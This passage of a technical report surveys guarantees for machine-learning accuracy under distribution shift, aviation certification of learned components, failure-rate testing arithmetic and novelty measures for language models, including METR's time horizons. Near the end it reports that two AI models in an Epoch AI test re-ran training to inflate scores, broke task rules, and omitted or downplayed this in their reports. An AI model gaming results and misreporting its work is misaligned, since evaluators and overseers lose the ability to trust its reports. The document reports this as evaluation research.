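| 0.1 | 2.3% | 5.7% | 20% |
| 0.2 | 8.4% | 14% | 32% |

A modest shift could make the errors of the most accurate model more than 200 times as frequent. A shift that makes the model's mistakes more common and changes nothing else reaches this bound exactly, so nobody could prove a smaller upper bound from the error rate and the size of the shift alone.

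Most real shifts aren't concentrated so precisely on a model's mistakes. In the earlier example, where night-time images rose from a tenth to half of all inputs, the error rate reached 5.5%. That shift has a Hellinger distance of 0.32, which gives an error bound of 32%, almost six times the true rate.

Weber and colleagues saw a similar gap when they generated 100,000 random changes in the mix of classes for CIFAR-10 and for Yelp reviews. The actual errors stayed well within the bounds. The researchers explain that random changes may miss the worst case and that the bound covers every kind of shift, not only changes in the mix of classes.

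The bound was much tighter in a test that used colour as a misleading clue. The training images showed the digits 0 to 4 in green and 5 to 9 in red, so the model learned to rely on colour. The researchers then mixed in digits with the colours swapped. If a model is always right on the original digits and always wrong on the swapped ones, a mixture with 10% swapped digits gives an error of 10%, which exactly equals the bound.

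The method's main advantage is that it works for large models. Weber and colleagues applied it to EfficientNet-B7, a large image classifier, on ImageNet, where no earlier method had given a meaningful guarantee. They also compared it on small artificial problems with two Wasserstein certificates, which both became looser as the networks grew, while the Hellinger bound hardly changed.

The main weakness of a bound based on the Hellinger distance is that the distance reaches its maximum whenever two distributions don't overlap. If a new camera makes every image slightly brighter than any image in the original data, the Hellinger distance is 1 and the bound is useless. The Wasserstein distance for the same change would be small.

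### The smallest shift that causes failure

All these guarantees require someone to decide how large a shift to plan for. In *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift*, Namkoong, Ma and Glynn (2022) instead let an engineer choose an intolerable error rate, then find the smallest shift that could cause it. They argue that engineers can judge a tolerable loss more easily than a plausible size of shift. Yu and colleagues classify this kind of stability as an intrinsic property of a model, which engineers can assess before they have any data from the new setting.

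Namkoong and colleagues measure a shift by its Kullback-Leibler divergence. For each kind of input, they take the logarithm of how many times more common it has become, then average this over the new distribution. The smallest shift that raises the average loss to a given limit multiplies the weight of each case by a factor proportional to e^(λ × loss), with λ just large enough to reach the limit. This makes high-loss cases more common and the rest rarer.

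When the score is only right or wrong, the calculation has two terms. For an original error rate e and a limit y, the smallest divergence is

**y·ln(y/e) + (1 − y)·ln((1 − y)/(1 − e))**

Suppose a model has a 1% error rate and the limit is 30%. To reach the limit, its errors must become 30 times as common, which reduces its correct answers from 99% to 70% of cases. The divergence is then 0.3 × ln(30) + 0.7 × ln(0.70/0.99) = 1.02 − 0.24, or about 0.78.

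Like the Hasofer-Lind index β, this divergence measures how close the nearest failure is. If the margin between strength and load is normally distributed, the smallest shift that brings the average margin to zero has a divergence of β²/2, or 4.5 when β is 3. But β also converts to a failure probability, because it is measured in standard deviations of strengths and loads whose variation engineers have studied. A divergence of 0.78 doesn't indicate how likely the mix of inputs is to change by that much.

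The value 0.78 has one interpretation in terms of probability. If the inputs don't shift, the chance that a batch of m independent inputs has an error rate of 30% or more is at most e^(−0.78m). For a batch of ten, this bound is 0.0004, and the exact chance is 0.0001. Both figures describe the chance of a bad batch through luck, not the chance that conditions change.

### Why the error rate alone is not enough

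The value of 0.78 is the same for every model with a 1% error rate. Suppose 1% of the test images were taken at night. One model gets every night-time image wrong and everything else right, while another gets 1% of images wrong at any time of day. If night-time images rise to 30% of use, the first model's error rate reaches 30% and the second's stays at 1%. Both have a smallest shift of 0.78 because the measure allows any set of mistakes to become more common, even if the images involved have no other feature in common.

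*The s-value* (Gupta and Rothenhäusler, 2021) converts the divergence D to a scale from 0 to 1 by calculating e^(−D), and suggests treating values above 0.6 as a sign of instability. Both models in the example score 0.46, so neither would raise concern.

The remedy is to restrict which shifts are considered. If only the share of night-time images can change, the first model still fails at 0.78, but no mix of day and night makes the second one fail. Gupta and Rothenhäusler define a version of their score that lets only chosen variables shift. They illustrate it with Anscombe's quartet, four small data sets that produce almost identical regression lines. In one of them, a general shift could reduce the slope to zero, with a score of 0.465, but no shift in the input variable alone could.

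Namkoong and colleagues applied the same idea to models that predict whether a low-income American has visited a doctor in the past two weeks. They trained three models on 2015 survey data with 396 variables. They let only ten of these variables shift, including employment, health status and enrolment in Medicaid (public health insurance), and set the limit at an error rate of 44%. The table compares their results with the formula for unrestricted shifts.

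| Model | Error rate in 2015 | Smallest unrestricted shift | Smallest shift in the ten variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM (boosted decision trees) | 14.87% | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| Logistic regression | 15.03% | 0.24 | 0.97 |
| Random forest | 15.29% | 0.23 | 0.71 |

The unrestricted measure can't distinguish between the models, but the restricted one ranks LightGBM as the least stable, even though it had the lowest error rate. LightGBM's performance did deteriorate substantially on later surveys, while that of the other two models did not. It had relied heavily on the number of home visits by health workers, and the pattern of those visits changed. This is good evidence for the restricted measure, but only for large differences. Logistic regression scored much better than the random forest on the restricted measure, yet the two performed about equally well in later years.

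To use the restricted measure, engineers must choose the variables in advance and assume that the distribution of everything else, given those variables, stays the same. They also need a second model to estimate the error rate for each combination of values, and errors in that model affect the result.

High limits are also hard to study because they depend on rare cases. Halving the error in an estimate of stability normally takes four times as much data. Namkoong and colleagues proved that when losses have a roughly exponential tail and the limit is about four times the average loss, any estimation method needs about 16 times as much.

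### Combining reweighting with altered data

Even a restricted version of these measures only changes how common existing cases are, so it can't account for a blurred image or a faulty sensor reading that never occurred in the original data. *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis* (Blanchet, Cui and colleagues, 2024) allows both reweighting cases and altering inputs. It penalizes altering an input in proportion to the square of the distance the input moves, adds a separate penalty for changing its weight, and finds the combination with the smallest total penalty that raises the error to the limit. The method reduces to the earlier reweighting measures if the penalty for altering inputs is infinite, and only lets inputs move if the penalty for reweighting is infinite.

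For right-or-wrong scoring, the extra information is each input's distance to the nearest point where the model would be wrong. The Hasofer-Lind index measures the same kind of distance, but from one average state instead of from every input. The per-input distances can distinguish a robust model from a brittle one with the same score. Suppose two models each have a 1% error rate and the limit is 30%, so reaching the limit means moving another 29% of inputs to points where the model is wrong. If the nearest 29% are each 0.1 units from an error in one model and 1 unit in the other, the average squared movement across all inputs is 0.0029 for the first and 0.29 for the second.

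The result depends on the penalties the measure assigns to altering inputs and to reweighting cases, which Blanchet and colleagues don't derive from data on real shifts. In their income-prediction test, a network trained on deliberately altered inputs was more stable when the penalty for altering inputs was low, and a network trained to give extra weight to difficult cases was more stable when the penalty for reweighting was low. A requirement based on this measure would therefore have to fix both penalties, and a developer could train a model to suit them.

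The method can also identify the variable a model is most sensitive to. The income models were unusually sensitive to whether a person was recorded as American Indian. One network was 82% accurate overall but only 72% accurate for the racial group it did worst on. Training it to withstand changes in that one variable considerably improved its accuracy for the worst-off group.

Finding the nearest error is hard for a deep network. Exact methods exist, but in the worst case their running time grows exponentially with the size of the network. Blanchet and colleagues use a step-by-step search, which may miss a closer error and so make the model look more stable than it is. The smallest shift it finds is therefore an estimate, unlike the certificates of Kumar and Weber. Gokavarapu and colleagues rightly warn against treating a failed search as proof of robustness.

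### Tighter guarantees and the size of the shift

Some newer guarantees take more account of how a particular model behaves. *Certifiably Robust Model Evaluation in Federated Learning under Meta-Distributional Shifts* (Najafi, Mahdizadeh Sani and Farnia, 2025) uses a model's results on one group of clients, such as hospitals or phone owners with private data, to give a guarantee for a different group. Some earlier methods take the average error and add a fixed penalty for the shift, which inflates the bound for a robust model. In this method, each client instead reports the model's error on its own data. If the new group contains the same types of client in different proportions, a model with a 1% error rate at every hospital gets a better guarantee than one that is perfect at most hospitals and poor at a few. To cover entirely new types of client, each client also reports the model's worst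 error under small changes to its data.

These guarantees need many clients. Even without a shift, the bound on the share of clients whose error exceeds a given limit includes a margin for having sampled only some clients. At 95% confidence, this margin is about 20 percentage points with 100 sampled clients and 7 with 1,000.

A stricter assumption about the shift can make the correction very simple. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) limits the largest change instead of the average one. Conformal prediction uses past errors to set a margin that contains the right answer a chosen share of the time. If a margin of 3 degrees works for 95% of temperature forecasts, and a shift changes no error by more than 0.5 degrees, a margin of 3.5 degrees is enough. *Data-driven Reachable Set Estimation with Tunable Adversarial and Wasserstein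 Distributional Guarantees* (2026) limits the average change, for predictions of where a moving system could go. The method allows for each path to deviate by a set amount, and the correction depends on the ratio of the average shift to that amount. If paths move by 0.01 on average, no more than 2% of them can move by 0.5 or more. *From Fragile to Certified* (2025) uses Wasserstein limits to check whether a model's fairness between groups would hold under a shift.

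All these results assume that the size of the shift is known. Weber and colleagues describe estimating the Hellinger distance from real data as largely an open problem, although it is easy to calculate if only the mix of classes changes and engineers know the new mix. The size is also easier to establish when a shift has a known physical cause. A manufacturer that changes a camera's sensor can photograph the same scenes with both versions, measure the average colour shift, and read the guaranteed accuracy from the certified curve. The guarantee covers the colour shift, but any other difference between the cameras still needs testing.

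## Aircraft systems with one failure rate inside a fixed domain

A certificate for a colour shift is useful when engineers know in advance which change to expect. Aviation regulators similarly expect the developer of a learned system to define its operating conditions in advance, show that the whole system fails rarely enough within them, and detect and handle any departure from them. This approach is the main alternative to a performance envelope.

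A single failure rate fits into the safety calculations that aircraft engineers already use. It limits total failures, which an envelope alone doesn't do. A monitor for a fixed domain can often check visibility, speed or location, which are easier to measure than novelty. The developer also can't get a looser limit for difficult weather by leaving it out of the training data.

If a backup can take over, engineers don't need to know how the model performs outside its domain. Suppose a system may fail at most twice in 10,000 uses. One use in 1,000 falls outside the domain, where engineers assume the model always fails. The monitor misses one in ten of these departures. Undetected departures therefore cause one failure in 10,000 uses, which leaves half of the allowance for failures inside the domain. An envelope would require testers to measure the error far from the training data, where examples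 are hardest to find.

### From a safety target to a required recall

In *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, Ganesh Pai of NASA's Ames Research Center derives the requirements for an emergency braking system on taxiing aircraft. A neural network detects the "No Entry" signs that mark restricted areas of an airport in images from a forward-facing camera. The system can brake by itself, but Pai considers only its warning to the crew. The pilots still have to watch for the signs, so a missing warning counts as a minor failure. Aviation guidance allows minor failures at a rate of up to 10⁻³ per flight hour.

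A fault tree traces an unwanted event back to the component failures that could cause it and gives each component a share of the tolerated risk. The share for missed signs is 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight. An average flight passes two signs, so Pai halves this to 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation, or one missed sign in 5,000.

The network examines 12 images as the aircraft approaches a sign, and the system confirms the sign if the network finds it in at least six. The system therefore misses a sign when the network misses it in seven or more images. If the network misses each image independently with probability p, then

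**probability of a missed sign = Σ C(12, i)·pⁱ·(1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, for i from 7 to 12**

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images from 12. This reaches the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ when p is about 0.124, which becomes the highest generalisation error (the expected error on new inputs) that Pai allows. For a margin, Pai sets the limit in testing at 0.1. The network's recall, the share of images with a sign in which it finds the sign, must therefore be at least 0.9. A network exactly at that limit would miss about one sign in 20,000.

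An earlier study of the same system used a rougher formula and accepted a p of 0.19 with five detections out of 12. Under Pai's formula, that design would miss signs twice as often as the limit allows.

Pai also calculates how much data would show that a measured error rate is close to the true one. The tolerance ε is 0.012, half the gap between 0.1 and 0.124, and the chance δ of exceeding it is 0.001. An inequality that holds for any distribution of inputs gives

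**n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)**

or 26,393 independent samples. Pai calls this number pessimistic. The usual normal approximation would give about 6,800 for an error rate of 0.1.

The derivation shows the value of setting a failure rate for the whole system. A network that errs on one image in ten can be good enough for a system that may miss at most one sign in 5,000, even though the network's error rate is far higher than the rates in safety standards.

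### Twelve images of the same sign

That conclusion depends heavily on assuming independence. At 30 knots an aircraft travels about 46 metres during the three seconds the design allows for a pilot to react, and then needs another 20 metres to stop. If the network can first detect the sign from 85 metres, it has little more than a second to process all 12 images. They show the same sign in the same light, so a network that misses it once will probably miss it again.

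Pai acknowledges that the images aren't independent, but argues that engineers can assume independence when they set requirements as long as they don't assume it when they check them. A developer must therefore also test the complete component on real sequences of images and count the signs it misses.

That second test is essential. If a network with a recall of 0.9 missed each sign either in all 12 images or in none, the system would miss one sign in ten, 500 times the limit. In a milder, more realistic example, 1% of signs have faded paint, and the network's mistakes are independent once the type of sign is known.

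| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Images missed, clean signs | 9.4% | 9.4% |
| Images missed, faded signs | 25% | 60% |
| Recall over all images | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Signs missed by the system | 1 in 5,700 | 1 in 150 |

Both networks meet the recall requirement, but only A meets the safety target. An envelope over novelty would reveal the difference if faded signs scored as far from the training data, because it would set a separate limit for them. A direct test of the system's failure rate would also reveal it, without any measure of novelty. About 15,000 encounters with signs and no misses would establish the limit at 95% confidence. At two signs per flight, that is 7,500 flights, a large number but feasible for an airline.

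Pai leaves robustness to future work but suggests how to include it. The allowed error of 0.124 would have one part for mistakes on disturbed or abnormal images and another for ordinary mistakes. This would be a budget rather than an envelope, because it would limit how much abnormal images add to the total error without limiting how often the network fails on them.

### European guidance and the joint standard

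In a March 2024 concept paper, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) defines an operational domain for the whole system and an operational design domain for the learned component. The paper's central idea is *learning assurance*, the planned steps by which a developer finds and corrects errors in the learning process. The developer has to show that the data is correct and representative, that the model performs adequately on operational data it hasn't seen, and that it's robust in all foreseeable conditions.

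*Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) describes some of the detailed objectives. Developers must choose performance measures, test the model on independent data that reflects operating conditions, and put numerical bounds on how well it generalises. They must also define requirements for the completeness, accuracy and labelling of their data. According to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026), developers must demonstrate complete coverage of the operational design domain, with no critical gaps.

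The scheme also includes checks after approval. Torens and Gupta (2025), in *Assurance Strategies for Safe AI Operation*, report that certification guidance requires supervision of environmental conditions during operation and calls for a check that they match the training distribution. In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) suggests asking how a developer will detect drifting data and declining performance after deployment, and whether the evidence covers abnormal and edge-case conditions. Regulators who ask these questions are already considering novelty, but novel inputs lead to a warning or a fallback instead of a different error limit.

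*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) points out that EASA's guidance doesn't specify tools or processes for meeting its objectives. It proposes deriving the component's design domain from the system's operational domain, a breakdown of the system's functions, and a description of how people will use the system.

SAE International and EUROCAE, two standards bodies, are writing a joint standard that regulators on both sides of the Atlantic could accept. According to their slides on the seventh draft, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), it covers only models that learn from labelled data before deployment and don't change afterwards. The draft goes no higher than level C, the second lowest of the four aircraft levels in the earlier table. It sets a single boundary, treating a deployed model as software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect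 and not qualified, and it equates safety in machine learning with performance at thresholds.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) draws a similar line, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues. It calls a model's output intended behaviour inside the operational design domain and unintended behaviour outside it. The agency also worries that the joint standard concentrates on how developers build a model and pays too little attention to the finished model. It wants evidence of the model's expected error, the confidence in its output, and its sensitivity to small changes in the input.

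The FAA's first example suits a fixed domain particularly well. Collins Aerospace, an avionics manufacturer, built a small neural network to replace a slower conventional algorithm that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots. A bad suggestion has limited consequences because the pilot decides. The FAA and Collins agreed on what evidence would show compliance, without relaxing the usual requirements. If the old algorithm can supply the right answer for any input, testers can run as many labelled trials as they like. They cannot do this for tasks such as recognizing a faded sign in the rain, because no algorithm supplies the right answers.

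Much of this framework was still provisional in late 2026. EASA published its first proposed rules on 10 November 2025, in response to the EU's AI Act. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that public comments had closed in March, that EASA's responses were pending, and that a second proposal would apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation. A new version of the concept paper was open for comment from June to 12 August 2026. EASA (2026) says it extends to operations where the human user, the most convenient fallback, is remote or absent. The joint standard, previously due in June 2026, was still a draft in October, according to EUROCAE's *WG-114* page. Publication was then planned for 31 December 2026 and guidance on use cases for mid-2027.

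### Covering a domain with test data

Complete coverage is hard to achieve for a camera. If ten conditions, such as weather and sign age, can each take five values, there are nearly ten million combinations. Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, consider it infeasible to test every situation a component could meet. One measure they use, k-projection coverage, is less demanding. With k set to 2, it checks that the data includes every pair of values, such as snow with an old sign. The ten conditions give only 1,125 pairs, but a dataset can include all of them and still lack old signs in snow at dusk.

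Sahu and Carlan also recognize that an input can lie inside the operational design domain but outside the training distribution. They address this by searching for test data that exposes mistakes, then adding a runtime monitor to catch inputs that the tests missed. In two case studies, on stop signs and railway tracks, measured performance fell on the enlarged test sets, as they intended.

Such a test set is good for finding faults, but its error rate is not the error rate in use. To estimate that rate, testers have to weight the results by how often each kind of input occurs in use, as in the earlier example of daytime and night-time images.

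### Failure rates weighted by use

In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021), Dong, Huang and colleagues apply this weighting across the whole input space, using the small cells of Zhao and colleagues' method. Software engineers call the exposure distribution an operational profile.

The chance of misclassification within each cell comes from a robustness test. Many such tests check only whether any small change to an image can make the model misclassify it. Dong and colleagues argue that measuring the proportion of changes that cause misclassification is more useful, because almost no model withstands every change and practical systems can tolerate some risk.

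Suppose testers have one labelled photograph in a cell. They make 1,000 slightly altered versions, and the model misclassifies 20, so the estimated failure rate in the cell is 2%. If the cell makes up 0.5% of use, it adds 0.0001 to the total failure rate. Testers save a lot of labelling by getting 1,000 trials from one label, but all the trials are evidence about the same small region.

The saving depends on the assumption that inputs with different correct labels are always at least some minimum distance apart, so that a small enough cell contains only one correct label. The assumption is reasonable for a photograph with a little noise, but a small change to a speed-limit sign can turn a 3 into an 8. The total also depends on an accurate operational profile, which is hard to estimate for images because the number of possible cells is enormous. Dong and colleagues recommend continuing to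 estimate the key quantities during operation.

They connect the total to system safety much as Pai does. Engineers identify hazards systematically, use a fault tree to divide the tolerated risk among components, and compare the result with an accepted standard, such as the safety of an equivalent system without AI or of a human operator. The researchers demonstrated the whole procedure on simulated underwater vehicles and a physical ground vehicle, and also applied it to a healthcare task. These demonstrations make the method more credible as an engineering procedure, but they can't establish that the estimated rates would hold for an aircraft, whose target may be thousands of times stricter and whose operational profile is different.

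The weighted total is still a single average, but a regulator could use the same cell estimates to check an envelope by adding a limit for each level of novelty.

### How many failure-free trials a limit requires

A developer can also test a failure rate directly, without dividing the input space. A system that fails with probability p has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of passing n independent trials, and testers need enough trials to make that chance at most 5%. This requires 29,956 trials without a failure for a limit of one in 10,000 and 29 for a limit of one in ten, the figures given earlier.

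A test that permits no failures can reject a good system because of one unlucky trial. Testers can permit a few failures if they decide the number in advance and run more trials.

| Failures permitted | Trials for a limit of 1 in 10 | Trials for a limit of 1 in 10,000 | Margin below the limit for a 90% chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 29,956 | about 28 times |
| 1 | 46 | about 47,400 | about 9 times |
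| 2 | 61 | about 63,000 | about 6 times |

Doubling the number of trials reduces the margin a developer needs from a factor of 28 to a factor of six. For a strict limit, the extra trials may cost less than making the system five times more reliable.

The trials have to resemble actual use and be independent of each other, which rules out counting successive video frames as separate trials. If engineers retrain the model, they also have to restart the count, unless they can show that the old results still apply.

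### Rates too low to test

By the same arithmetic, testing cannot confirm that a system meets the rates aviation sets for its most dangerous failures. The table assumes a constant failure rate and no failures during the test.

| Limit per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time for one aircraft | Time for 1,000 aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 4 months | 3 hours |
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 years | 12 days |
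| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,400 years | 3.4 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 342 years |

The table assumes that the aircraft fly continuously. With realistic schedules, testing becomes impractical somewhere between a failure rate of 10⁻⁵ (level C) and 10⁻⁷ (level B). EASA and the joint standard also stop at level C for now, though EASA cites limited experience and the lack of accepted methods for showing compliance at higher levels.

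Ricky Butler and George Finelli, of NASA, made this argument about ordinary software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They also considered using several independently written programs that vote on the answer. If the programs failed independently, each would need only modest reliability. But testers would have to show that the failures are independent, and measuring how rarely the programs fail together takes as long as testing one extremely reliable program. The same objection applies to two neural networks that watch for the same obstacle.

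*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. An assessor starts with no view about a program's failure rate and then sees it run for t hours without failing. Under a standard statistical model of that initial ignorance, the program has only a one-half chance of running another t hours without failing. After 1,000 hours without failure, the assessor can't be confident of the next 1,000, let alone a billion. A feasible test can justify a claim of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour only if the assessor was nearly convinced of it beforehand.

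Other evidence, such as a simple design, a mathematical proof or a long record with similar systems, can supply some of that prior confidence. Learned systems usually have little such evidence. A developer can still use one in a dangerous function if the surrounding system tolerates its failures, as the braking system does by leaving the pilots in charge.

### A strict limit near the data and a loose one far away

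An envelope is strictest where test inputs are easiest to collect. The 29 trials needed for a loose limit on unfamiliar inputs add only 0.1% to the testing needed for a limit of one failure in 10,000 on familiar inputs. Those trials would probably expose a system that fails on most unfamiliar inputs. For example, a network that misses 60% of faded signs would almost certainly miss at least one of 29.

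But a loose failure limit for far inputs is compatible with a strict total limit only if far inputs are rare. In the braking example, suppose half of the allowance of 2 × 10⁻⁴ goes to far signs and the system may miss one in ten of them. Then at most one sign in 1,000 can be far. Showing this at 95% confidence would take about 3,000 signs from ordinary use, none of them far. The signs wouldn't need labels, but the test would need a reliable measure of novelty.

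If the total allowance were 10⁻⁹ per input, the same division would require far inputs to be rarer than one in 200 million, and showing that would take about 600 million inputs. A developer who uses a fixed domain needs a similar amount of evidence to show that undetected departures from it are equally rare.

An envelope also does not make the strict limit on familiar inputs easier to prove. Even if a system's error rate never falls with distance from the training data, 29 trials without an error on far inputs would establish only that it errs on no more than about one in ten familiar inputs. The other 29,927 trials must still use inputs near the training data, and a limit of 10⁻⁹ on familiar inputs would require three billion trials.

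## Language models and agents, where novelty is hard to measure

A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text. Further training turns it into an assistant, or into an agent that works through a task in many steps with tools such as a web browser. Companies train these models on much of the internet and seldom publish the details, so an outside tester usually can't calculate how far an input lies from the training data. Testers have tried three substitutes for this distance: how often similar text occurs in the training data, how far a problem departs from a well-known version, and how much time has passed since the end of the training data.

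### Frequency in the training data

Frequency comes closest to a true novelty measure because it depends on what the model has seen. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) used it to plot a performance curve for BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters and open training data. For each quiz question, they counted the training documents that mention both the subject of the question and the answer. BLOOM answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around ten such documents and more than 55% when there were around 10,000.

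Rare facts might simply be harder, so the researchers also retrained a smaller model without some of the relevant documents. Its accuracy fell on the corresponding questions, which is good evidence that scarcity in the training data causes errors.

BLOOM is far weaker than current models, and a model that can search the web relies less on memorizing rare facts. The larger problem is deciding what to count. Counting the documents that mention two names makes sense for a quiz question, but there is no obvious equivalent for a request to fix a bug spread over 40 files. *OLMoTrace* (2025), a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, can search trillions of words of open training data within seconds, but it finds only exact matches, so a paraphrase or translation of a very common text would have a count of zero and look completely new.

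Only the developer of a closed model can do the counting. A regulator could require developers to report the results, but would need a way to check them.

### Altered versions of familiar problems

Testers don't need access to the training data if they alter a problem that is almost certainly in it. Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) did this in *MATH-Perturb*, making two new versions of each of 279 problems from the hardest level of a well-known mathematics benchmark. One version could still be solved by the original method, while the other kept similar wording but changed the problem so that this method no longer worked.

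On the second set, OpenAI's o1-mini lost 16.5 percentage points of accuracy (46 problems) and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking lost 12.9. Models sometimes applied the method they had learned for the original problem without checking that it still worked. Both models are long superseded, so the size of these drops is weak evidence about current ones.

The design of the test matters more for an envelope. Both versions of a problem can differ from the original by only a few words, so a distance that counts changed words would rate them equally novel, even though one requires a different method. That version may also be harder even for someone who has never seen the original, so part of the drop in performance may come from difficulty rather than novelty.

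Altered problems also share the weakness of distorted photographs, since training on them makes them familiar without changing their distance from the original.

### Time since the training cut-off

Most developers publish the date when a model's main training data ends, called the training cut-off. In *Are LLMs Prescient?*, Dai, Teehan and Ren (2025) generated questions from each day's news between January 2020 and December 2024 and asked models to predict the answers. Over the period, average accuracy declined by 21.55% on true-or-false questions and 11.33% on multiple-choice ones. Letting the models consult older news articles raised their accuracy, but accuracy still declined over time.

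This curve is easy to produce, and a developer can't easily dispute the dates. But it compares two different tasks. The model may recall the outcome of an event before the cut-off from its training data, whereas it has to forecast the outcome of a later one. A drop in performance between the two doesn't show how well the model would handle a new kind of legal document or computer program.

Age is also only a rough guide to novelty. A tax return filed yesterday is newer than any training data but nearly identical to millions of earlier ones. An old dictionary of a nineteenth-century dialect may be absent from the training set.

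### A training method that two models had not seen

Novelty after the cut-off should matter a great deal in research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Epoch AI asked models to invent a way of training language models that would match one in a recent paper they hadn't seen.

That paper, *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), addresses a limitation of the usual method, which gives a model a single score for each attempt at a problem. The new method, SDPO, also turns written feedback, such as error messages, into a more detailed training signal without a separate teacher model.

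GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 GPU-hours, a strong existing method to improve on, and no internet access. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But it also slowed training, and the figure fell to 15% after Epoch corrected for that and excluded improvements that broke the task's rules. In the longer report of the same title, Owen (2026) puts Fable 5's share at 2%, which the summary describes as a failure to improve.

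Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. They did better, though neither fully matched it. Astra had the highest score, with a method built on a partial reconstruction of SDPO. Its account never mentioned SDPO, but it had searched the starting code for the name. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several bad results.

Familiarity is the most likely explanation for Astra's result, as Owen and Bye also conclude. But the newer models were also better overall. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports scores on Epoch's index of overall capability of 166 for Astra, 164 for Fable 5.1 and 162 for Sol. Some of the improvement might therefore have appeared even on a method that none of them had seen.

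A better-controlled comparison holds the model fixed and changes only the information available to it. In a separate experiment, Epoch gave Fable 5 the text of the paper, and the model still fell short of the published result. Carrying out the idea was therefore difficult in itself, and a novelty measure wouldn't capture that difficulty. Because the experiment used only one paper, it also can't show how performance changes at intermediate distances from the training data, such as for a method that resembles one in that data.

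The models' own reports would have been poor evidence for a requirement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs to get a better score by chance, and both recognised in their working notes that this would inflate the result. Fable 5 mentioned the repeats only in passing in its report, and Sol left them out. Anyone who tests an envelope on open-ended work therefore has to check the results independently, which is slowest and most expensive on the unfamiliar tasks that matter most.

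### Task length and the time horizon

The best-known performance curve for language models uses task length instead of novelty. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured by how long skilled humans take, at which METR expects the model to succeed half the time.

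METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals to do software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It runs the model six times on each task, checks the runs for cheating, and fits this curve:

**success rate = 1 / (1 + e^(−b·log₂(h/t)))**

Here t is the human time for a task, h is the 50% horizon (the task length at which the success rate is one half), and b is the steepness of the curve. In METR's original set of tasks, b averaged about 0.6, so doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8.

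*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November, reports time horizons of up to 27 hours for the best public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. In March 2025, the longest horizon was about an hour, and METR estimated that horizons had doubled every seven months on average since 2019.

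The rate of growth is more certain than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation. A consistent error in the human times, as large as the usual difference between two people, would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Counting the people who failed raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. Long tasks are a particular weakness because only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in the set METR (2026) introduced in January had measured human times.

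Task length doesn't track difficulty evenly either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming a straight-line relationship. Difficulty for the models hardly rose between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, then climbed steadily. Extending a model's horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

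METR calls the horizon a measure of difficulty. It is based on how long tasks take people, which doesn't depend on the model's training data. Moving a large company's website to a new programming language might take a person a week, but most of the steps appear in many public examples. A question about a programming language invented last month is entirely new, even if a person can answer it in five minutes. If the solution to a 20-hour test task leaked into a model's training data, the task would become familiar to the model, but its human time would still be 20 hours.

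### What 50% success leaves out

A time horizon corresponds to the median capacity on a fragility curve, and a larger b corresponds to a smaller spread. The table compares the formula's results for two hypothetical models with the same 27-hour horizon.

| Required success rate | Longest task if b = 0.6 | Longest task if b = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| 80% | 5.4 hours | 9.3 hours |
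| 90% | 2.1 hours | 5.0 hours |
| 99% | 8 minutes | 47 minutes |

Both models would pass a rule requiring a 27-hour horizon, but one reaches 99% reliability on tasks nearly six times as long as the other does. The 99% figures in the bottom row are the least trustworthy. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could change the result.

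Even the 80% horizon depends on the shape of the fitted curve. METR (2026) notes that a formula with two adjustable values can't fit the top and bottom of the curve separately. If a model starts to solve a few extremely long tasks, the whole curve flattens, and the 80% horizon can fall even though the model does no worse on any task. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that METR's 80% horizons are wrong by an order of magnitude. For an envelope, testers would do better to use the raw failure rate in each band of task lengths, as with distorted photographs.

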